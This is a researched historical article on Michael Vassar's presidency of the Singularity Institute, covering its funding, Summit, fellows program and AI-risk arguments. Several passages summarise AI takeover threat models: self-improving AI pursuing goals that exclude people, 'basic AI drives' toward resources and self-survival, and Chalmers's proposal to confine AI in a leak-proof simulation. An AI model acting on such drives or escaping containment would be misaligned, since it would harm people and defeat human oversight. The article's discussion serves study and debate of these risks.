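# Michael Vassar as president of the Singularity Institute, 2009–2012

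## The institute Vassar took over: its aims, people and money

Michael Vassar was president of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area, from early 2009 until about January 2012. SIAI studied the danger, ignored by most AI researchers at the time, that machines might one day become far more intelligent than people and cause human extinction. Vassar ran the organisation, dealt with its donors and looked for researchers. Its income grew by about half between 2009 and 2011. He inherited the institute's ideas, its best-known writer and its largest donor, so it is harder to determine how much credit he deserves for that growth and for the institute's other results.

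### What SIAI was for

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and theorist of AI, founded SIAI in July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. Its first stated purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In the next few years Yudkowsky concluded that a superhuman machine would not necessarily follow human morality, and safety became the central problem. SIAI is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky chairs it and Malo Bourgon is chief executive, according to the 2024 tax filing in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. Nate Soares is president, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. MIRI now campaigns for governments to halt dangerous advances in AI. *An International Agreement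 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI's Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes the terms.

Three ideas united the early institute: the intelligence explosion, existential risk and Friendly AI. In an intelligence explosion, a machine that is good at designing AI designs a better machine, which is better still at designing AI, and so on. If each round is quick, AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it before anyone had time to react. SIAI expected this of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. An explosion that went wrong would be an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future. SIAI's answer was Friendly AI, its term for a very capable AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way. A system that rewrites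 itself might also rewrite its goals, so in 2011 SIAI's staff counted among their main research questions how a program could go on changing its own code and still keep one fixed goal.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had been SIAI's Director of Research, complained that nobody at the institute had written its case out as a clear argument, so he did it himself. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, reconstructed it in four steps:

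1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to care about people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with a roughly human set of values could soon drift into having no regard for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level it is fairly likely to improve itself very fast, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless its designers had made it provably Friendly from the start, the result would probably not respect humanity's right to exist.

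Anyone who accepts all four steps should expect a successful AGI project without such a proof to kill everyone. Goertzel found the first step reasonably plausible and doubted the rest. He argued that human values have changed throughout history and look fairly robust. He thought a sudden takeoff was very unlikely before some system had clearly reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. Researchers could then build artificial toddlers and robot helpers, study their behavior, and form a theory of AGI ethics from the evidence. He also doubted that safety could be proved, because a proof would depend on current physics and on an exact definition of "Friendliness" that nobody had.

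Much of the disagreement is about whether people will learn enough from weak systems before strong ones arrive. Someone who holds SIAI's view has good reason not to build AGI yet, and Goertzel gave this as the reason the institute's researchers were doing no practical AGI work.

### Vassar's route to the presidency

Vassar came from the institute's circle of supporters. He entered Penn State at 16 to study biochemistry, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Michael Vassar*, a profile written before his presidency. There he discovered transhumanism, the movement for using technology to go beyond human biological limits, and molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way to make goods molecule by molecule. He worked in several biology laboratories and at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, then turned to economics and business. He earned an MBA at Drexel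 University, served with the Peace Corps in Kazakhstan and worked at Aon, the insurance broker. His last job before SIAI was as chief strategist of SirGroovy.com, a music licensing firm he had founded.

His early writing was largely about nanotechnology. In his article "Corporate Cornucopia", he argued that companies would develop molecular manufacturing more slowly than its enormous value suggested, because the opportunity was so sudden, easy to copy and important to armies that no firm could easily capture the profit. The profile also records two opinions that bear on his later work. He believed that important progress would have to come from small groups of individuals, and he supported SIAI's Friendly AI proposal while being "concerned about the realism of this approach".

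Vassar had already raised money for SIAI before he became its president in 2009. In May 2007 SIAI announced a $400,000 matching drive, backed by PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, to pay for research on "safe, stable self-improving systems" (Boing Boing, *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"*, 2007). The Lifeboat profile credits Vassar with raising a $200,000 challenge grant that summer. This was probably the half of the $400,000 that large donors pledged in advance, with the public to supply the rest. Vassar himself claimed "a major role in arranging matching funds".

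Vassar succeeded Tyler Emerson, who had been executive director since March 2004. Under Emerson, SIAI had moved from Atlanta to the Bay Area, won Thiel's support and started the Singularity Summit, its annual public conference. Vassar took over in the first weeks of 2009 and announced himself on 16 February in a post now titled MIRI's *Introducing Myself*. (The institute has since put its new name into its old web pages.) He wrote that volunteers, donors and aspiring researchers should now write to him rather than to Emerson.

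### The plan of February 2009, and what came of it

In the same post, Vassar said he would build on the Summit and increase the institute's research, especially publications that improve thinking about the potential and safety of advanced AI. His model for these was two chapters Yudkowsky had written for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford volume. He would recruit research fellows and give grants to promising scholars outside the institute, as SIAI's Canadian arm had done with a prize for Shane Legg's work on "Machine Super-Intelligence". He also planned two projects to improve forecasting: a survey of expert opinion on when advanced AI would come and how dangerous it would be, and a software tool for combining a person's judgements about the future.

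SIAI did finish the tool, which it called The Uncertain Future. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) explained the design in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, at a philosophy conference that July. Users of the website answer separate questions, such as how long computing power will keep growing at its historical rate, how much computation it would take to model the brain, and how likely a nuclear war is. They answer each one by drawing a probability distribution, a curve showing how likely each possible value is. The program then combines the answers in a Bayes net, a model in which arrows show which factors influence which others, and calculates the odds they imply for when human-level AI will arrive.

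The separate questions are meant to counter a known tendency to put too much confidence in one vivid story about the future. If someone's favourite story needs three independent things to happen and they give each a 70 percent chance, the whole story has a chance of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. Rayhawk and colleagues reported that many users found their main scenario held less than half of their total probability.

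The site reached its beta version in December 2009, and SIAI released the code as open source in February 2011. Vassar can take only a little credit for it, because work had begun in 2008 and he wrote in a post that the content and algorithms were complete, with only the interface and the public release left.

The survey has left no such trace. *SIAI – An Examination* (Reinhart 2011), by Brandon Reinhart, an outsider deciding whether to donate, does not include it in its list of 2009 papers and talks, and it does not appear in the detailed chronology in Timelines. The closest thing to it is a feature of The Uncertain Future, which was designed to show relevant experts' views beside each question so that users could defer to them on subjects they did not know.

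The plan did better on research output, though the output was modest. Reinhart lists five papers by SIAI's staff and visiting fellows in 2009, four of them for conferences on computing and philosophy. The resident research staff grew from three to four by the end of 2010.

OpenCog, an outside project that SIAI was already funding, fared worse. It was an open-source attempt to build AGI, run by Goertzel, and SIAI and his company, Novamente, had given it seed money in 2008. According to Goertzel, the relationship "diminished substantially" when Emerson handed the leadership to Vassar. SIAI decided that OpenCog was no longer within its focus, and Goertzel, who had never directed any other research there, gave up the title of Director of Research and stayed on as an adviser. He does not blame Vassar for the change, and wrote that he enjoyed working with him on the board of Humanity+, a transhumanist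 association. Whoever made the decision, it fits the institute's doctrine that AGI without a safety proof would end in extinction, which gave it little reason to fund an attempt to build one.

In 2010 the institute also changed the statement of purpose on its Form 990, the annual tax return for US nonprofits. Since 2007 its stated purpose had been to develop a safe, self-modifying AGI. The new purpose was to develop the theory of such an AGI, to support research by others, and "to otherwise improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances". The last clause would cover almost any existential risk. It suited Vassar, whose colleagues said in 2011 that he wanted to organise good thinkers to work on important problems beyond AI.

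### Income and donors

The institute did all this on a small budget. In February 2011 its staff told Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that it spent about $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned $80,000, Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer Amy Willey about $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. The Visiting Fellows program, which housed volunteers for short stays, cost about $15,000 a month. Together, the four salaries and the program came to about $406,000 a year, roughly four fifths of the institute's spending.

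These were estimates from memory, and they were low. Willey wrote afterwards that gross receipts for 2009 had been $631,794, a year in which SIAI also lost nearly $119,000 to theft. ProPublica's extracts from the Form 990s give the next two years:

| | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | $756,002 | $664,211 |
| Income from programmes | $158,891 | $282,134 |
| Total revenue | $914,898 | $946,356 |
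| Expenses | $644,669 | $955,744 |
| Net assets at year's end | $439,831 | $430,443 |

Total revenue jumped in 2010, producing a surplus of $270,229, so SIAI must have begun that year with only about $170,000 in hand. Revenue rose again in 2011. Donations fell by 12 percent, but growth in programme income, which in earlier years had come entirely from the Summit, more than made up the difference. Expenses rose by 48 percent, so Vassar's last full year ended with a small deficit and enough reserves for between five and six months at the new rate of spending.

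A few people supplied much of the money. By Reinhart's reading of the returns, Thiel gave $125,000 in 2007, before Vassar took over, Robert Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. Forbes (2009), in its coverage of that year's Summit, put Thiel's gifts at "more than $100,000", which was true but well below the total. In the year before the GiveWell interview, Thiel gave $250,000, equal to about a third of all donations in 2010. Reinhart had expected many small donors and admitted that he had been wrong, though he thought the base was widening. Donors also helped govern the institute. According to a comment under Reinhart's article, the board in 2011 consisted of Vassar, Yudkowsky and three recent major donors.

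The most important new supporter of these years was Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and a founder of Skype. SIAI's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days searching the Bay Area for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, had found nobody, and had become a donor. In December 2010, Tallinn and Edwin Evans, a software executive and long-time donor, offered to match gifts up to $125,000. Tallinn explained in MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010) that he had found no organisation near home that took the problem as seriously as SIAI did, and that he thought it "worth following them across 10 time zones". MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011) announced that donors had met the target within the month, bringing the total to $250,000.

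Tallinn and Evans kept giving. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists both, along with the Thiel Foundation, among contributors of $500,000 or more. Raising money was Vassar's job, but Tallinn's support can't simply be credited to him, because the staff describe Tallinn as testing arguments that were mostly Yudkowsky's.

### Who did what

Vassar managed the institute and raised money. By early 2011 he was also working on the Persistent Problems Group, a proposed panel of experts who would make sense of confused scientific literature in fields such as nutrition.

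In February 2009, the month of Vassar's announcement, Yudkowsky started Less Wrong, an online forum on rationality. In April he finished the Sequences, a long series of essays that he was turning into two books at the time of the GiveWell interview. SIAI called Less Wrong a key place for recruitment, and many of the visiting fellows had first come across the institute there. Several of the institute's larger donors later discovered it through a Harry Potter novel that Yudkowsky began publishing online in 2010. Some of the institute's growth under Vassar therefore came through Yudkowsky's projects, which Vassar did not run.

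Salamon looked after the first visiting fellows. By 2011 Jasen Murray had taken over the program, and Salamon was working with Carl Shulman, another researcher, to get the institute's ideas into academic publications. Willey arrived as an intern in September 2009 with a law degree from New York University, and within two months she had discovered the theft. SIAI made her chief compliance officer in December and chief operating officer the following April. She also became executive producer of the Summit, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Head of Events*. The Summit brought in most of the money SIAI received from outside its circle of donors.

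## The Singularity Summit and the Visiting Fellows program

SIAI had held three Summits before Vassar became president. It started the event at Stanford University in 2006 with Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the best-known popular writer on the Singularity. The Singularity is the point at which machines overtake human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. The Visiting Fellows program opened in June 2009, four months after Vassar announced his new role, and followed a summer internship program that SIAI had begun in 2008.

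### The Summit's size and money

| | Place and date | Attendance | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | San Jose | Smaller than 2009 | First Summit with entry fees and sponsors |
| 2009 | New York, 3–4 October | More than 800 | $498 for a weekend ticket |
| 2010 | San Francisco, 14–15 August | Said to be the largest so far | First surplus; SIAI's programme income $158,891 |
| 2011 | New York, 15–16 October | – | SIAI's programme income $282,134 |

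The Summit probably grew under Vassar, though the figures are incomplete. Reinhart found from the tax returns that the 2009 event was larger than the San Jose one, and he repeated a report that the 2010 event was larger still. The 2009 attendance figure of more than 800 and that year's ticket price come from *Machine Intelligence* (Myers, 2009), a Forbes article on the Summit.

Few of those 800 people can have paid the full price of $498. In 2010, when the Summit was supposedly bigger, SIAI's entire programme income came to less than $200 per person for an audience of 800. Unless SIAI cut the price steeply that year, many people must have attended at a discount or for free.

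Reinhart is also the source for the claim that the 2010 Summit was the first to make a surplus. He wrote before he had the 2010 tax return, so he probably got this from the institute. SIAI's staff similarly told Karnofsky in February 2011 that the Summit was "(slightly) revenue-positive". The surplus does appear to have been small. The 2007 Summit cost $101,577, and Reinhart found that the cost had risen every year. If the 2010 Summit cost at least as much as the 2007 one, and if all its income went into the programme figure, its surplus was at most about $57,000. Most of SIAI's much larger surplus that year therefore came from donors.

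Programme income rose by 78 percent in 2011. This is the best evidence of growth in the whole period, if the Summit still brought in nearly all of that income. But SIAI did not yet treat the event as self-supporting. In the summer of 2011 it ran a matching drive for up to $250,000 and told donors that the money would help fund research and "stage the upcoming Singularity Summit" (Singularity Institute, 2011).

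Reinhart thought the Summit was good value, arguing that if a conference covers its own costs, any donor or researcher it wins over comes free. Karnofsky told SIAI's staff that many impressive people were loosely connected with the institute, for instance by speaking at the Summit, but that few explicitly endorsed its mission or its ability to carry it out.

### Speakers and press

The programmes support Karnofsky's view. Vassar opened the 2009 Summit and moderated a discussion near the end, but his institute took up little of the two days. The schedule in Ross's *Singularity Summit 2009* lists 29 items. SIAI representatives gave four of them: Vassar's introduction, two talks by Salamon and one by Yudkowsky. Other talks covered quantum computing, building with DNA, self-driving cars and the biology of ageing.

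Some speakers disagreed with SIAI about its main concern. Salamon argued that people will build machines far cleverer than themselves to solve problems beyond human minds, much as they built cranes to lift what their muscles could not. She said that if such a machine has goals that differ from ours, it will compete with us for resources and we will lose. She concluded that the right goals have to be part of the basic design from the start, and she thought this called for more care than looking after nuclear weapons.

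Anders Sandberg, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected the first AI to be a copy of one person's brain. Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* explained that this person's character traits might then spread through every later system, which would make Salamon's plan harder to carry out. Stephen Wolfram, creator of the mathematical software Mathematica, expected AI to come out of a search through all possible programs. He was not worried about extinction, since a program that exists to find new knowledge would gain nothing by killing people. Itamar Arel, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, thought AGI might be only ten years away. When he asked for a show of hands, most of the audience disagreed, according to *Singularity Summit 2009*, a talk-by-talk account by the science blogger Razib Khan.

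Thiel's talk was the oddest from SIAI's point of view, because he was its most important donor and said he feared a delayed Singularity more than the disaster the institute existed to prevent. He asked the audience to vote on which of seven futures worried them most. The options included killer robots, an engineered plague, runaway global warming and a nuclear war that started between Israel and Iran. Thiel chose the last on the list, that the Singularity would take too long to happen, because he thought the economy would decline without new technology.

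Reporters enjoyed themselves but mostly left unconvinced. Stuart Fox of Popular Science called Kurzweil "the man everyone came to see" and doubted that anybody had any idea what would happen after machines surpassed us. Glenn Derene of Popular Mechanics thought the speakers made it all sound too easy, and promised to unplug any computer that began to improve itself and take a baseball bat to it. SIAI argued that such a computer would improve too quickly for anyone to get the chance. The science writer Ronald Bailey reported the institute's actual point, that a superhuman machine might get rid of people because it had other uses for the matter they are made of. Myers found that the crowd's favourite was a talk on self-driving cars, with videos. He also quoted a sceptic from outside the summit, Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, who said that nobody there had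 ever mentioned the Singularity and that "we don't think about it."

Later programmes were similarly mixed. The 2010 speakers included Irene Pepperberg, who studies parrot intelligence, and James Randi, a magician famous for exposing psychics. In 2011, the year IBM's computer Watson won the quiz show Jeopardy!, SIAI invited David Ferrucci, who had led the Watson project, and Ken Jennings, one of the champions it beat. Tallinn, the economist Tyler Cowen and the professional sceptic Michael Shermer also spoke that year. Some coverage had become more favourable by then. Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010* reprinted a description of the event as "the world's leading forum for serious discussion of incredible things to come".

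Khan admitted that he went mostly to socialise, like many of the people he saw lounging in the coffee room, and expected to get more from the contacts he made in bars than from the talks. The Summit's largest consequence came from a meeting off stage, but one talk also mattered a good deal.

### David Chalmers and the academic debate

David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher known for his work on consciousness, told the 2009 audience that he was an outsider, then explored the Singularity's premises. He did not think that copying human brains would lead to superhuman AI. He proposed evolving it instead, by putting many programs in a simulated world, keeping the cleverest and repeating the process. Once the simulated minds became as intelligent as people, they would create something cleverer than themselves, as people had done, and the process would continue. It would stop only if one of them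 foresaw that creating something cleverer than itself was a bad idea.

As a safeguard, Chalmers proposed making the simulated world "leak-proof". People would control everything that went in, and the minds inside would not learn about their makers until it was safe. SIAI hoped to give a machine the right goals before it became powerful, whereas Chalmers would confine it while people learned what its goals were. If the machine surpassed humans anyway, they could shut it down, live alongside it as a lower form of life, or merge with it. He preferred merging, by replacing a person's neurons with digital ones, one at a time while the person was awake, to preserve their identity without a break.

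Chalmers developed these ideas into a paper, "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis". In its 2011 appeal to donors, the Singularity Institute said that it had helped him write the paper, and that an entire issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* and a Springer book were devoted to responses. The institute, which was asking for money, did not explain what the help had been. The order of events still favours the institute, because Chalmers gave the talk at its conference before the academic debate began. The institute's own papers went mostly to small conferences, so the talk was probably the most useful thing the Summit did for its ideas. It took place in Vassar's first year as president, but his part in it is unknown.

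### DeepMind's founders meet Peter Thiel

In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, a 34-year-old neuroscientist and former game designer from London, gave a talk at the San Francisco Summit called "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI". He wanted to borrow the brain's general methods, such as the way it replays the day's experiences during sleep and draws general lessons from them. He rejected two older approaches, writing out all the rules of thought by hand and copying the brain's physical wiring. His first slide carried the name DeepMind, which nobody had used in public before.

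Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a feature for the magazine 1843, reports that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited, and that the lecture was an excuse to get a minute with Thiel. Hassabis would not be interviewed for that article, but he later confirmed the main point to Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) in *Ego, fear and money*, their history of the AI race for the New York Times. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," he said. Hassabis had been one of the best young chess players in the world and knew that Thiel loved the game, so he planned to use it to get Thiel's attention. They met at a party at Thiel's house in San Francisco, where there was a chessboard in the living room.

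Metz and colleagues credit Yudkowsky with the introduction. According to a reviewer in *Book Review*, Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, a 2026 history of DeepMind, adds that Shane Legg, DeepMind's co-founder, brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to Thiel. Legg already had ties to SIAI. Its Canadian arm had awarded him a prize for a doctoral thesis that proposed a formal definition of machine intelligence, according to TEDAI's *Shane Legg*, and he was also on the 2010 programme.

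Thiel and his venture capital firm became DeepMind's first major investors, putting in £1.4 million of the £2 million it raised, by Hodson's figures. Hassabis formally founded the company that November. Google bought it in January 2014 for about $600 million. Elon Musk had also invested, and Metz and colleagues trace his decision to start OpenAI partly to his anger at losing DeepMind to Google.

Vassar does not appear in any of these accounts. He was president of the institute that provided the occasion by running the conference, and someone there must have put Hassabis on the programme. But the introductions went through Legg and Yudkowsky, and the money was Thiel's. Hassabis had also prepared for a year and might well have reached Thiel some other way.

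It isn't obvious that SIAI should have wanted credit for the meeting. The institute had dropped OpenCog soon after Vassar took over, and a year later its conference helped DeepMind, a much better-funded AGI project, get started. DeepMind's founders took the danger seriously and believed this made them the right people to build AGI. Someone who agrees with them can consider the meeting the Summit's greatest success, but anyone who fully accepted SIAI's argument would have to consider it a serious mistake.

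### The last Summit

SIAI held one more Summit after Vassar left, in San Francisco on 13 and 14 October 2012, with the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker among the speakers. Singularity University, an educational company associated with Kurzweil, bought the Summit's name from the institute that year, according to Davis (2025), a long-standing member of the Less Wrong circle, who remarks that nobody has heard of the Summit since. The Summit had produced most of the institute's earned income, and the 2009 audience had come to see Kurzweil.

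### How the fellows program worked

In the summer of 2009 fifteen Less Wrong readers moved into a big house in Santa Clara, in the south of the Bay Area, with whiteboards and a list of projects. In December Salamon opened applications year-round. Fellows could stay from a week to three months. SIAI covered their room, food and, if needed, flights, but paid most of them nothing.

Applicants sent one short email with a résumé and a few sentences about why they were applying. Salamon believed that several brilliant people had never written because they thought they weren't good enough, so she urged anyone in doubt to apply and let SIAI decide. She wanted people who were serious about reducing existential risk, and counted high analytic intelligence and success in mathematics competitions in their favour. One reader who had taught mathematically gifted teenagers objected to counting competition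 success, because in that reader's experience students who were good at contests and little else often attempted only the problems they were confident of solving.

Life in the house was loosely organised. A Swedish software developer who spent five weeks of holiday there in 2009 worked on the Summit's website, on The Uncertain Future and on papers with Shulman and another participant, Nick Tarleton. The rest of the time went on reading, games, trips to San Francisco and long discussions of decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Kaj Sotala, who came in April 2010, kept Yudkowsky company while he worked on his rationality book, and on the first day Yudkowsky broke his own record for words written. Someone who stayed for two weeks compared it to a very long Less Wrong meetup with training exercises, and singled out Vassar when praising the conversation.

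That remark is one of the few signs of what Vassar personally did for the program. Salamon and then Murray ran it, and Yudkowsky was not involved. Murray told Karnofsky that the program had "served a lot of different purposes" but was mostly a way to bring interesting people into contact with the institute for a few months.

By early 2011 the work had become more theoretical. The fellows were trying to model Friendliness and formalise updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that would have looked best before it learned anything about its own situation. They were also studying ways to raise human intelligence and the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in such a large universe. If something usually destroys civilisations before they spread, humanity's chances of settling other star systems are poor.

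### What the program cost and produced

The program cost $15,000 a month. Murray and two researchers, Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk, each received $1,500 of that on top of room and board, which left roughly $10,500 to house and feed everyone and pay the other bills. A full year would have cost $180,000, more than a third of what SIAI's staff thought the institute spent a year.

SIAI's staff told Karnofsky that the program had "almost paid for itself in terms of donations", but they gave no breakdown. If that means fellows and their friends gave nearly $180,000 a year, they would have supplied almost a quarter of SIAI's donations in 2010. Many fellows were Less Wrong readers who already cared about the cause, and some of them might have donated without living in the house.

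The clearest result was a handful of papers. Reinhart's list for 2009 includes one by de Blanc, then a visiting fellow, on whether expected utility can be calculated for a fully general AI. Shulman wrote two others, with co-authors including Tarleton, on how to give machines a morality when people's moral theories disagree. Shulman also wrote alone about arms control and the intelligence explosion. From the start of 2010 to the summer of 2011, SIAI reported three chapters for an academic book called *The Singularity Hypothesis* and "several other papers", but did not separate the fellows' work from the staff's.

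Karnofsky told the staff that the institute had accomplished few things that many people attempt and few manage, and that its publications were in philosophy, which he considered of doubtful relevance to building safe AI. The staff accepted that an outsider might see it that way and said they were now trying to publish in traditional academic journals.

The program did better at finding people. De Blanc had become a research fellow by 2011, and others who first came for short stays kept writing for Less Wrong and helping with SIAI's projects. Two later managers, Willey and Vassar's successor, Luke Muehlhauser, came to the institute through internships. SIAI's staff was so small that even a few good recruits might justify a year's rent, though the institute had taken interns before the program existed.

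The program ended in March 2011. Its replacement, the Rationality Boot Camp, was to run from the first week of June to mid-August. The new name marked a shift in emphasis from recruiting volunteers for the institute's projects to teaching people to think better. The idea appealed to some donors. Reinhart began studying SIAI's finances after pledging enough money to send one person to the minicamp, a shorter version.

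In its summer appeal, the Singularity Institute called the minicamp "wildly successful". A reader replied on Less Wrong that the only evidence so far was the institute's own claim and a few participants' accounts of how they felt, and asked how anyone would know if the minicamp had failed.

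## What Vassar said in public about AI risk

Vassar made his public case about AI in interviews, short talks and a few articles. He gave the fullest version in a February 2015 Big Think video, three years after he left SIAI. His remarks as president are shorter, and one or two are close to jokes, but they contain most of the same argument.

### From nanotechnology to AI

According to James Barrat, who interviewed Vassar for *Our Final Invention*, Vassar had been thinking of working on the dangers of nanotechnology until 2003. That year he met Yudkowsky, whose work he had read online for years, and learned of a threat from AI that seemed nearer and worse. Greater Kashmir's *Looking into the Future* reprints the passage.

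He continued with the earlier subject for a time, writing NanoShield, a proposal for the Lifeboat Foundation, with the nanotechnology theorist Robert Freitas. Freitas explains in *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship"* that they were responding in part to the fear of "gray goo", tiny self-copying machines that eat the living matter of the Earth.

In *Corporate Cornucopia* (2006), Vassar ranked AI as a greater danger than grey goo. He divided the risks of molecular manufacturing into economic disruption, deliberate abuse and too much computing power, which he called the "final and most critical danger". He argued that cheap computers and better knowledge of the brain would make AI easier to build than to control, and that this would lead to human extinction.

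Vassar reasoned that the intelligence needed to build AI safely stays about the same however much computing power there is, while the intelligence needed to build it unsafely falls as computing power grows, presumably because brute-force search can substitute for understanding. Better computers therefore let more people build a dangerous AI without increasing the number who can build a safe one. Vassar presented this as his impression and gave no evidence for it.

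Vassar thought the company that first mastered nanotechnology should sell computers good enough to dominate the market but far less powerful than it could make. It should also restrict its own computers, in case an employee tried to evolve an AI on them. He considered these hardware limits a stopgap. In the long run he wanted the world's research to shift from making machines more intelligent to making people more intelligent.

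### The argument

His later statements fit together as four premises:

1. People can build an AI far more capable than themselves. Myers quoted him in October 2009 as saying that after the Singularity humans "will be as powerless as jellyfish are in today's world".
2. The AI will have whatever goals its makers give it, and these need not include anything people value. Vassar explained this in September 2009 on a podcast, The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe's *Episode #218*.
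3. A powerful enough AI with other goals will rearrange the world to suit them, and people will not survive. He spelled this out in the 2015 video, after he had left office.
4. Nobody can restrain such a machine once it exists. This also comes from the 2009 podcast.

If all four are true, the makers have to get the goals right before they switch the machine on. Vassar told Barrat that people should still develop AGI, but with "much more scrupulous caution than would be necessary for dealing with Ebola or plutonium". Barrat's book came out in 2013, but it describes Vassar as the institute's president, so they probably spoke before January 2012.

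Vassar gave most of his reasoning for the second and fourth premises on the podcast. The hosts assumed that SIAI wanted to constrain AI with something like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. Vassar said that constraining a god would be suicide. He saw no sense in creating a machine that wanted to destroy people and then trying to stop it, when its makers could instead choose what it wanted.

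The hosts then asked whether a machine that kept rewriting itself might turn from benign to malignant. Vassar replied that a change of goals doesn't count as an improvement. He said an AI that wants ice cream will never decide that it wants chocolate instead, however clever it becomes. One host pointed out that it might decide to make the ice cream out of human brains. Vassar agreed, and said SIAI's answer was to make the machine want whatever humans value, which it would probably have to learn by examining human brains.

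The ice cream example is a real argument that an AI has a reason to keep its present goals if it judges every change by them. But Vassar limited the claim to a single AI that has no randomness in it and is not copied from a human. He also told the hosts that the makers specify everything about the machine, and shortly afterwards that people find human value hard to describe. The makers can't simply specify human value if they can't describe it.

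For the third premise, Vassar relied on "basic AI drives", a phrase of the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Omohundro's idea is that systems with very different goals will tend to want some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival, because these help with almost any goal. In Big Think's *Better-Than-Human AI Would Undoubtedly Eradicate Us, with Michael Vassar* (2015), Vassar tied this to the decision theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that an agent whose choices are consistent in a few specified ways acts as if it gave every outcome *o* a value U(*o*) and picked the action *a* with the highest expected value:

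EU(*a*) = Σ p(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here p(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes that action. Suppose U counts only how many digits of pi the AI has calculated. Turning a city into computers then scores higher than leaving it alone, because the city's residents add nothing to the total. Vassar said that a value function "uniquely specifies some configuration of matter in the universe", and that making that configuration one we would like would take a great deal of planning.

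The theorem doesn't prove that much. It allows any U, including one that a small result fully satisfies or one that heavily penalises large changes to the world, and many configurations might tie for best. Vassar's conclusion also requires that builders will in practice end up with an open-ended goal that leaves people out, and he did not argue for that. Even so, he said in the Big Think video that nobody could "intelligently, honestly, and reasonably be uncertain about" his conclusion.

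He gave the least support for the first and fourth premises. His comparisons to jellyfish and gods show how large a gap in ability he expected, but they give no reason to expect it.

### "Killed by robots"

At a reception before the August 2010 Summit, in an apartment borrowed from Thiel, Vassar offered a reporter two possible futures. In one, "you and everyone you love are going to be killed by robots", and in the other you never die. According to The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds*, he said it with a hint of mischief, and added that some very clever people could make a strong case for each outcome, so it was worth paying attention. Big Think reprinted the line without the addition, as an "A.I. guru's" view of what technology had in store for humans, so it read as a forecast rather than a remark about two arguments worth hearing.

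Even with the addition, the line leaves out his main condition, that extinction follows if people build AGI *without due caution*. It also leaves out every outcome between extinction and immortality. His own remark about jellyfish the previous October describes one such outcome, in which people are powerless but still numerous. "Robots" is misleading too, since on his argument an AI could kill us without malice or a metal body if it had another use for the matter we are made of.

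Other speakers at the same Summit were much less definite. Goertzel told The Independent that he would be among the least shocked if the Singularity came in 2015, and wouldn't be amazed if it took until 2100. Hassabis thought AI was so far from dangerous that researchers needed to do much more work before they could properly analyse the dangers.

### Human reasoning as the main obstacle

In the 2015 video, Vassar concluded from his certainty that the major threat to humanity, ahead of AI itself, was the lack of "social, intellectual frameworks" that would let people agree quickly on conclusions somebody had already shown to be compelling.

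His evidence was the career of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Vassar said that Bostrom had understood the danger 20 years earlier, and that by 2005 the arguments were good enough to convince any sceptic willing to examine them. Yet Bostrom had to spend another ten years becoming the director of a prestigious institute and writing a rigorous book, *Superintelligence*, and even then he persuaded only a minority of able people. Vassar thought the philosophy involved was about as hard as Plato's puzzle of how one object can be both bigger than a second and smaller than a third. He argued that institutions that failed at something so easy could not be trusted with biotechnology or the economy, where the risks were less likely to cause extinction within a few years but were more immediate and far more complicated. He therefore called better institutions humanity's highest priority in the long run.

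All this assumes that the case about AI is as easy as Vassar said. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel had named Bostrom, Kurzweil and the economist Robin Hanson as people who knew SIAI's view well but did not accept its strong form. Bostrom could consistently believe that AI might kill everyone and doubt that it almost certainly would. If informed people reasonably disagreed about the strong claim, its slow acceptance is poor evidence that institutions can't think.

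The theme is much older than the video. The Lifeboat Foundation profile, from before his presidency, records his belief that the world, seen as one collective intelligence, had been dying since the First World War. QuoteWise attributes to him an undated message to SL4, a mailing list on the Singularity, arguing that people are so far from rational that "a highly rational infrahuman GAI would still be a massive existential threat" (GAI means AGI). If this is right, a machine less intelligent than people could still be dangerous, and the argument needs a much weaker assumption than its first premise.

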